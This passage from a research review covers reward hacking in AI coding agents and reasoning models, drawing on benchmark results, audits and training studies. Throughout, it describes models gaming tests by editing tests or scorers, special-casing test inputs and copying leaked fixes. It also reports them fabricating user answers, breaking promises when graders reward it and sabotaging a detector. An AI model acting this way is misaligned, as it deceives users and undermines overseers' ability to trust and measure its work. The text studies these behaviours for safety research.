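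Forbidding the exploit outright lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales almost disappeared, which suggests that some models had treated the original sales rules as negotiable. The original prompt made the quota the top priority and only advised the model to "avoid" large discounts. The prohibition again had a smaller effect in programming. Each prohibition named the exact exploit, but someone giving a model real work will seldom know in advance what to forbid.

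*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven leading agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judged 57.1 per cent of the runs to be reward hacking. A prompt with a more general warning, which stressed validity, had less effect and lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. This is a problem for the self-correction hypothesis, because a model that notices a shortcut must also be inclined to reject it.

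The chains of thought in Thaman's benchmark also show models reasoning about exploits, as the loophole hypothesis predicts. Among models that displayed their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the exploit was efficient or practical. One model noticed a folder of precomputed data and wrote that checking it first would be quicker than scanning the logs. However, a model's written justification may not be the actual cause of what it does.

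### Whether more capable models take fewer shortcuts

If reasoning training increases shortcuts by making models more capable, the most capable models should take the most. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, reported the opposite. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs from written specifications, ranging from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The measure of reward hacking was the gap

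Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. More capable models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. The gap was larger for longer programs. In the worst tenth of cases, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length.

One agent, Codex, cheated when asked to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own program looked up each test program and returned the stored output. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden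 ones. The search procedure that managed the run chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

But Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits like this. More often, an agent had built parts that worked separately but not together. For example, one agent's database could join tables, group rows and filter results, and it passed every visible test. It passed only 35 per cent of the hidden tests because the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. A weak programmer could easily make the same mistake in good faith.

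The gap therefore reflects both the agents' willingness to cheat and their ability to do the work. Zhao and colleagues partly separated the two by letting the agents see tests that combined features. This cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, so the agents could already do better but had no reason to. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed, which suggests that the agents could not do the work. SpecBench shows that more capable models build programs whose parts work together better, but it is weak evidence that these models are less willing to cheat.

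Zhao and colleagues let the agents revise their programs repeatedly, using three procedures for choosing which version to work on. The typical gap never disappeared, and the worst gaps often widened as the revisions continued. Repeated revision resembles high reasoning effort in that it gives an agent more chances both to improve its program and to find something that merely passes.

Other comparisons of more and less capable models are inconsistent. Rogero notes that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found more reward hacking in more capable models, except among the GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that no honest solution can pass, showed the same pattern, except among the Claude models. Capability can raise or lower the rate, because a more capable model finds more exploits but can also solve more tasks without them. On the train puzzles, the full GPT-5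 took four shortcuts and GPT-5-nano took hundreds, probably because GPT-5 could find the rules.

Models can learn exploits and gain real ability in the same training run. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with built-in loopholes. In one, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were rare, they learned to report success whether or not they were right. Exploits arose in almost all the experiments, often while the models were also getting better at the intended task. A comparison of models before and after training therefore includes both changes.

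### How much of the rise comes from the training itself

Models do not always learn to exploit a loophole, even when training rewards it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the solution in another. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing its numbers or rewriting the checker. Of eight models trained by RLVR alone, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

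Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not learned to cheat, trained them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the RLVR. All of these solutions had passed the checker, but about 1.2 per cent had done so by cheating. This time, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat in 80 to 90 per cent of their responses during RLVR, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the checker, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had discovered cheating through RLVR alone changed the puzzle's target number.

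These results make any comparison between finished models harder to interpret. Two models may differ in their exploit rates because one of them learned from a few hundred bad examples, and outsiders seldom know what a company's training data contained. Reinforcement learning still produced most of the cheating here, since the models hardly cheated before it.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also found that rewarded errors did not become more common when models were trained with lenient programming tests. The small model in the main experiment already wrote the same wrong programs before training. After 400 steps, a copy trained with about a hundred extra tests per task scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new tasks than the one trained with the original three or so. Two other small models gave similar results, although rewarded errors became rarer in one of them.

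In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest why such experiments disagree with those of Helff and colleagues. The three researchers trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. In some runs, each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, while in others several problems, or all 64, shared the same one. The verifier made the same number of errors in every case.

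Before training, about 13 per cent of the rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5 per cent when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all the problems shared the same wrong answer, the average ended at 16 per cent, but results varied so much between runs that the increase could be chance. With larger training steps, the shared wrong answer became more common by 60 percentage points, while the separate ones still became rarer.

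This happens because the same parameters produce the answers to all the problems. Marking an answer wrong on one problem makes the network less likely to give it on others, and marking it correct makes the network more likely to. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered. A buggy program usually passes the tests for only one task, so training on other tasks may discourage that kind of bug. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so training on other puzzles may encourage it. This explanation fits both results, but it comes from a network with about 100,000 parameters, and nobody has yet tested it on a large reasoning model.

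The main comparisons also predate the leading models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates for o3 and R1-Zero show the effects of reasoning training with the verifiers and safety training used in 2025, and cannot be assumed to hold for newer models.

A better test of reasoning training itself would be to reward long reasoning only on tasks with no known loophole, then test the model on different tasks that have one. If the model exploited loopholes more often than it did before training, rewarded cheating could not be the cause. Helff and colleagues came close to this when they trained a model with the stricter verifier, but they tested it only on more train problems.

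## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

In the comparisons of models before and after reasoning training, shortcuts increased most in programming. Language models now do much of their programming as part of coding agents, which combine a model with a program that lets it act on a computer. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as ones for reading files, editing them and running commands. It carries out each action the model requests and adds the result to the model's input, until the model replies without requesting another action.

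Developers usually train and score these agents on real faults in public software. *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) describes how they build such a task. They copy a project's repository, which contains its files and a history of every change, and reset it to just before somebody fixed a particular fault. The agent gets this old version and a written description of the fault, called an issue. Hidden tests fail on the old version and pass once the fault is fixed. The agent earns the reward if its version passes these tests. Nobody has to read the code, so developers can produce such tasks in large numbers.

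The method only works for bugs that somebody has already fixed, so a correct answer is usually on the public web and sometimes in the agent's own copy of the repository.

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this kind. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that people have checked, and SWE-Bench Pro contains longer tasks. OpenAI reports that leading models raised their pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

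### Ways to pass without fixing anything

An agent can special-case the tests by writing code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected outputs, as the "compiler" in SpecBench did by looking up stored results. It can also edit or delete the tests, or interfere with the scoring program. Or it can find the published fix and copy it.

Special-cased code fails on inputs the agent has not seen, so extra hidden tests should expose it. Comparing the test files with the originals reveals any edits. A copied fix is harder to detect because it is correct and will pass any fair test. Only a record of what the agent did can show that it copied the fix.

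*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that special-case or edit tests: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model that judged each attempt. The agents worked on programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, in a setup that made both shortcuts easy. Measured against human review, the language model judge worked very well in clear cases, and adding hidden tests helped little.

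Some wrong programs pass without any trick, because the tests are too weak. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found incorrect fixes that passed the tests in 28.5 per cent of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 25 per cent of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a training environment. On tasks that people had rated equally difficult, 134 models scored an average of 14 points higher when the tests were weak. Weak tests probably account for part of the difference, though these tasks may also be easier in ways the raters missed.

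### What METR found in 2025

The public record of these shortcuts in leading models largely begins in June 2025 with METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. METR, which tests what AI agents can do on their own, had been giving them tasks in software development and AI research. One task asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast version of a standard calculation. Instead, o3 wrote a program that found the correct result the scorer had already calculated and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. In other runs, o3 changed how the scorer compared results so that any two would match, or replaced the scorer with one that always reported success.

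METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run. Agents working on RE-Bench could read the whole scoring program, which METR suggests made the program easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. Reward hacking may also have been more common on RE-Bench because its tasks were harder.

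To find these cases, METR looked for improbably high scores on RE-Bench and had another model flag suspicious runs on HCAST, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand. When it tried both methods on an older Claude model, each missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be considerably higher.

o3 could often recognise that its solution was not what the user wanted. After it had planned the exploit in the fast-calculation task, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR then added different instructions to the prompt for another task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results:

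| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With only 20 runs per prompt, differences of 10 or 15 points could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell whether any of the wordings helped. None came close to stopping the behaviour. Human testers, who earned more for higher scores, almost never behaved this way, and METR knew of one case. But people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

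More detailed instructions seem to work better. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so those increases may be due to chance.

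### Tests that contradict the specification

METR had to read transcripts to decide whether a high score was genuine. ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini released in October 2025, avoids this by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification.

Suppose the specification asks for a function that adds two numbers, but one test requires 2 + 3 to equal 6. A correct function fails that test, so an agent can pass only by departing from the specification, for instance by returning 6 for those two inputs, or by changing the test. The pass rate on tasks like this therefore measures how often agents take shortcuts.

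According to NIST, the US standards institute, some leading models took the shortcut in most cases. The same models would probably take it less often in ordinary work, because no task on ImpossibleBench can be passed honestly. The benchmark also doesn't show why an agent followed the tests over the specification. The agent may have been trying to get a passing score, or it may have treated the tests as the better guide to what the user wanted.

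### Looking up the published fix

In June 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own models, reported how often an agent copies a known fix. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit of 731 runs on SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. Cursor used an AI agent it had built to judge whether Opus had retrieved the known fix in each run. The agent saw the task and the full record of the run, but not whether the run had passed.

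It concluded that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of the successful runs. In 57 per cent of all runs, Opus had found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it had found the fix in the later history left in its copy of the repository.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for downloading software packages a task might need. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

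Opus's score fell by only 14 points, although retrieved fixes made up 63 per cent of it, or about 55 of its 87 points. If Opus had been unable to solve any of those tasks itself, its score would have dropped to about 32 per cent. It could therefore apparently have worked out about three-quarters of the fixes it looked up.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it competes with Anthropic's coding tools and recommends benchmarks built from private code, as its own is. But the results also reflect badly on Cursor, because its own model lost the most points on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain gives no error rate for the AI judge, though the fall in scores does not depend on the judge's verdicts. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), researchers in China closed the leaks in the same benchmark and found a similar effect, with one of the highest-ranked models losing 21.48 points.

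In Jain's results for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 seemed to rely more on published answers when it was set to reason more. Without access to the answers, it lost 8 to 9 points at its two highest effort settings and 4 to 5 points at the three lower ones. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1 and 4 points, so newer models do not all rely on published answers to the same extent.

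### Whether training teaches agents to look

o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's evaluations, and models do not learn from being tested, so METR suspects that o3 learned during training to pass tests without doing the task. If a training task came from a public repository, a model would earn the full reward by finding the published fix.

For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model described in early 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team compared how scores on SWE-bench Verified changed during training with and without a block on this shortcut. Rogero treats the comparison as evidence that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat. Without a block, a rising score may reflect better programming, more copying or both. The block was imperfect, however. When the team stopped agents from using certain commands to reach GitHub, the site that hosts most public code, the agents tried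 others.

The AI company Poolside came across the same effect by accident. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run for the company's Laguna M.1 model. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20 per cent to about 64 per cent, enough to put it ahead of much larger models at the top of the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks did not jump. They had left the later history of each repository in the tasks, and this caused the jump. Because it happened within a single run, differences between companies or base models can't explain it.

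If agents acquire a general habit of searching for answers, they should keep searching when there is nothing to find. Gui tested this in November 2026 with 20 tasks that do not appear in public benchmarks, taken from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later history from the repositories, blocked the internet and let the agents read files but not change them. Eight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax attempted each task three times.

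Nearly all of them looked for the answer anyway. They usually tried to solve the task themselves first and began searching when they got stuck. Some searched the repository for later changes, then checked parts of its storage that programmers rarely open, and finally searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the software or the hidden tests. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. In another, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the project had fixed the bug and tried to download the fix. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code.

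Gui recorded search behaviour by each of the two MiniMax models on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, but by Kimi K2.7 on only one. That task was to repair a fault in the build system, which normally involves inspecting the installed packages.

Gui reports that models searched for answers mostly on the hardest problems. None did so on two of the simplest tasks, one of which was correcting an email address in a copyright notice. But Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts at a task, which identifies tasks that models sometimes solve. Gui had also picked all 20 tasks to be challenging. The result is more convincing because shortcuts also increased with difficulty in Thaman's experiments and the train puzzles.

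Gui concludes that the models learned to search in training environments that leaked the answers. This is an interpretation, since Gui did not train any models or examine how the developers had trained these ones. However, the Poolside run shows that models can learn this behavior from such environments.

Gui also ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline and found nothing except that it inspected installed packages in the build-system task, so Gui considers the earlier problems with Claude models resolved. Jain's audit contradicts this, because the same model looked up the answer in more than half of its runs. The model's rate evidently varies with the set-up. The two tests gave it different tools and instructions, and Jain used the highest effort setting and allowed web access. Jain also notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping made it search for answers more often.

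Blocking access to the answers works only if models can't get around the block. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests.

### Rates in late 2026

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable rates for current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

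| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), so the order of the leading models means little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

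The low rates at the top show that a highly capable model need not cheat often. But a model that rarely cheats in one evaluation may cheat more elsewhere, as the conflicting results for Opus 4.8 show. Some models also behave differently when they believe they are being tested.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), the research organisation Transluce counted two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 sessions of ordinary use. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. "Monitor evasion" means weakening checks or reviews without the user's permission, for example by disabling a test. "Overselling" means leading the user to believe that the work is more complete, or better tested, than the agent had reason to think.

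Claude Opus 5 judged each session against written rules. Misbehaviour counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against every severe verdict and could overturn it. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 per cent.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 blank answers. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved them all as the user's decisions. The user found out only after wondering why no questions had appeared.

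At a rate of 1.9 per cent per session, someone who ran 50 sessions would have a 62 per cent chance of at least one severe case of monitor evasion, if sessions were independent. Transluce's figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's, because Transluce looked for different behaviour and nobody had designed the tasks to tempt the agents. Transluce also warns against using its data to rank models, because each model worked on different tasks for different users.

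### Whether passing the tests is doing what was asked

One objection to all these figures is that an agent told to make the tests pass has done what it was asked to do. Programmers look up existing fixes all the time, and few employers would want them to solve a problem again when a good solution is already public.

This objection conflates two questions that NIST separates: whether the model violated the spirit of the user's instructions, and whether its solution spoiled the measurement. Only the evaluator's intent matters for the second question, so it makes no difference whether the prompt prohibited the shortcut or whether the model understood that it was unwelcome. If a benchmark is meant to measure how well agents fix bugs, a copied fix makes the result misleading even if the agent did nothing wrong. It also makes comparisons unfair to models that solve the tasks as intended.

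Opus 4.8 may have behaved as a sensible programmer would, but its score of 87.1 per cent in Cursor's audit still mixed skill at fixing faults with skill at finding existing fixes. Jain accepts that a test can legitimately include looking things up if it is meant to measure that skill.

To show that a model went against the user's wishes, researchers need evidence of what the user wanted and how much of that the model could tell. METR's evidence on o3 is fairly strong, because o3 kept planning exploits after being told not to cheat and, when asked afterwards, answered that one of its plans was not what the user intended. But on some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions did match the user's intentions. A model's later answers also may not reflect what guided it at the time.

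Researchers define cheating differently, so their published rates are comparable only where the definitions agree. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Under that definition, copying a fix from the open web might not count if the task didn't forbid it, but Cursor's judge would count it. Gui excludes routine commands that list a repository's whole history, even if they reveal later changes. Gui also excludes fixes that a model remembers from its training text, although these distort a measurement of problem-solving as much as copied fixes do. METR counted runs in which o3 tried to read answers that did not exist, though it said it was unclear whether this was cheating.

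The kind of shortcut matters to a user who wants working software. A copied fix may be what they need, but special-cased code will fail when they give it a different input. Weakened tests can hide that fault and later ones.

Copying causes a different problem when training rewards it. The agent gets better at finding fixes that other people have written, which doesn't help it fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

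## Whether models learn to aim at the grader

A coding agent that searches for a published fix may do so out of habit, which training strengthened because searching often led to a reward. Or it may have inferred that hidden tests will decide its score and that the published fix will pass them. The agent would behave the same way in both cases unless it received information that the grader now penalised copied fixes. An agent acting out of habit would then keep searching, at least until further training weakened the habit, whereas an agent acting on information about the grader would stop at once.

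Acting on such knowledge is called reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A "belief" here is anything the model has learned about the grader, true or false. The grader can be the program that scores the model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. The same model may seek reward in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

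Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that has learned to skip every difficult test is reward hacking, even if it has no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model with a flawless grader isn't hacking, because it earns reward by doing exactly what its developers want.

### Turner's argument and the reply to it

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a model with reward doesn't necessarily make reward the model's goal. Reward strengthens whatever led to it or, in Turner's phrase, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

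Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and the movement of its arm, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could now seize the button and press it, but no reward has ever strengthened its computations about the button. Pressing it would also train the robot to pursue button presses instead of putting rubbish in the bin. A robot that has learned to pursue clean floors would therefore avoid pressing the button.

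Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward just as strongly as for reward itself, in response to the objection that it selects for whatever gets the most reward. If the robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours earning reward. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes but did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes.

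Turner allowed for exceptions. Intelligent agents would probably value reward a little, as people value pleasure. Training on a broad set of tasks might also strengthen thoughts about reward in particular, because tasks such as solving mazes and writing sonnets have little else in common. And Turner had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. Today's reasoning models are trained on many kinds of task, and they start from language models already trained on text about graders, test suites and reinforcement learning. Thoughts about the grader can therefore occur early enough in training for reward to strengthen them.

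The argument for expecting reward-seeking is that, as Højmark and colleagues put it, tracking the grader is a reliable strategy under almost any reward function. If training contains 100 kinds of task in equal numbers, a trick that suits one kind can earn a reward on 1 per cent of tasks, while a habit of working out what the grader checks can help on all of them.

A model can earn reward by working out what the grader wants or by working out what the user wants, and when the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, neither habit has an advantage. But if the grader rewards the wrong thing on 5 per cent of tasks, a model that always does what the user wants will lose the reward on those tasks, while one that always satisfies the grader will still earn it. Real models do neither perfectly, and a model can guess wrongly about its grader. Still, every fault in the grader pushes training towards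 satisfying the grader rather than the user.

The two sides are also arguing about slightly different things. Turner doubted that agents would make reward, rather than completing the task, their main goal. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes a model that satisfies the grader only as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it.

### Why ordinary tests cannot separate the two

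Developers can expose most shortcuts by changing the test, as X-rays from new hospitals exposed the pneumonia detector. But every new test of a language model has its own grader, and a reward-seeker can aim at that grader too. If it correctly predicts what the grader rewards, it will score as well as a model that has the goals its developers intended. More varied training has the same weakness, because the training algorithm can't penalise a model that correctly anticipates every grader.

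A model's chain of thought sometimes shows that it is aiming at the grader. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A late version of OpenAI's o3 wrote that it would satisfy the grader. On tests designed to bring out such reasoning, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent, so they must have taken some of those actions without discussing the grader.

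Researchers at Anthropic have also looked for grader awareness inside their models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal vectors detected signs of it, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, the researchers pushed the model's internal vectors away from its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the representation was helping it earn reward.

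One could also tell the model what the grader wants and see whether it complies, much as *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* did with hints about higher-reward answers. But a capable model may recognise this as a test. Højmark and colleagues quote a transcript in which a model chose what users preferred, reasoning that graders would reward that choice, and the test would have counted this as loyalty to users.

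### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed what the model believed before testing it. Their technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks that all treat some claim as true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on that information, so that the model being trained would have no behaviour to imitate.

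Changing beliefs about the grader alone turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) may infer that users like them too, and write them to please the users. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other read the reverse. A model that follows the grader will write more comprehensions in the first copy, and one that follows users will write more in the second. The measure is

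Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where R is how often the copy's code has feature f, G is the grader, D is the other authority, and ¬f is the alternative to f. The logit of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Odds are useful here because a habit that already appears in 98 per cent of programs can rise by only 2 percentage points, however strongly the model responds.

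They repeated this for two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling. They pitted the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European Union law on code style, which was a control that should carry little weight. They trained each copy on about 20 million tokens of documents, split equally between the grader and the authority it was pitted against.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean towards the grader. The method is therefore more trustworthy for showing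 how training has changed a model than for ranking the authorities a single model tries to please.

### What happened to o3 during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its abilities. None had received any safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the lean towards the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, those gaps would probably have grown too. The trend towards the grader was clear on short Python problems but mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

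A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on honesty. In their test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model must then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
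|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards completing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |

Both checkpoints broke their promise more often in the top row than in the bottom one, the opposite of what a model that followed OpenAI's leadership would do. The gap grew from 16 percentage points for the early checkpoint to 78 for the late one. Switching the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one.

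The late checkpoint already broke its promise in nearly 87 per cent of runs before it read any of the documents, so the documents about task completion did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The model could keep a promise, but it did so mainly when it believed it would be rewarded. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. The gap also widened on another task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

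Training a model to hack had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing coding tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on short Python problems. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style, comprehensions or loops, was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the trained version. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the model had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

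For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had the impression that this model learned less from its training. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company.

These results come from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on so many documents may change more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not compare the copies with the originals on a wide range of unrelated prompts. They also had to adjust the documents and the training extensively before the method worked. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the model may not seek reward, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that someone had planted the belief.

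The experiment nonetheless settles part of the argument with Turner by showing that reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks can make a language model's behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader rewards. It is still an open question whether such a model values reward for its own sake, because the method would give the same result for a model that pursued reward as a means to another goal.

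### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat could also change in ways unrelated to its score. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a pretrained model and trained it further on text that included ways to cheat at programming tasks. Then they rewarded it for passing real coding tasks, drawn from Anthropic's own training, that they knew it could cheat on. One trick was to end the test program early with the code that signals success.

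At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its misconduct rose on every measure the researchers used, although they had not trained it to misbehave in those ways. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning that hid a harmful aim behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

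Sabotaging a detector earns no reward, so simple reward-seeking does not explain this well. The researchers propose that the model had learned from its original training text that cheating goes with other bad conduct, so learning to cheat made the other conduct more likely. In support of this, cheating led to much less of the other bad conduct when the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

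The experiment was designed to make cheating easy to learn, so it shows what can happen when a model cheats successfully, but not how often this happens in normal training. A later Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

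An earlier experiment found that cheating spread much less. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained an older Claude model on increasingly serious exploits, from flattering users to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. When they then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, it rewrote that code in far fewer than 1 per cent of trials. The two studies used different models, and rewriting one's own reward is a rarer and more specific act than the misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues measured in the later study. Together, the studies suggest that learning to cheat can change a model's conduct broadly without giving it a strong tendency to tamper with its reward.

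### When a model knows that it is being tested

By late 2026 the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheated in published tests such as Gray Swan's. Discussing such findings in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) raised the possibility that reward hacking was ending. A small experiment from the previous month is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion.

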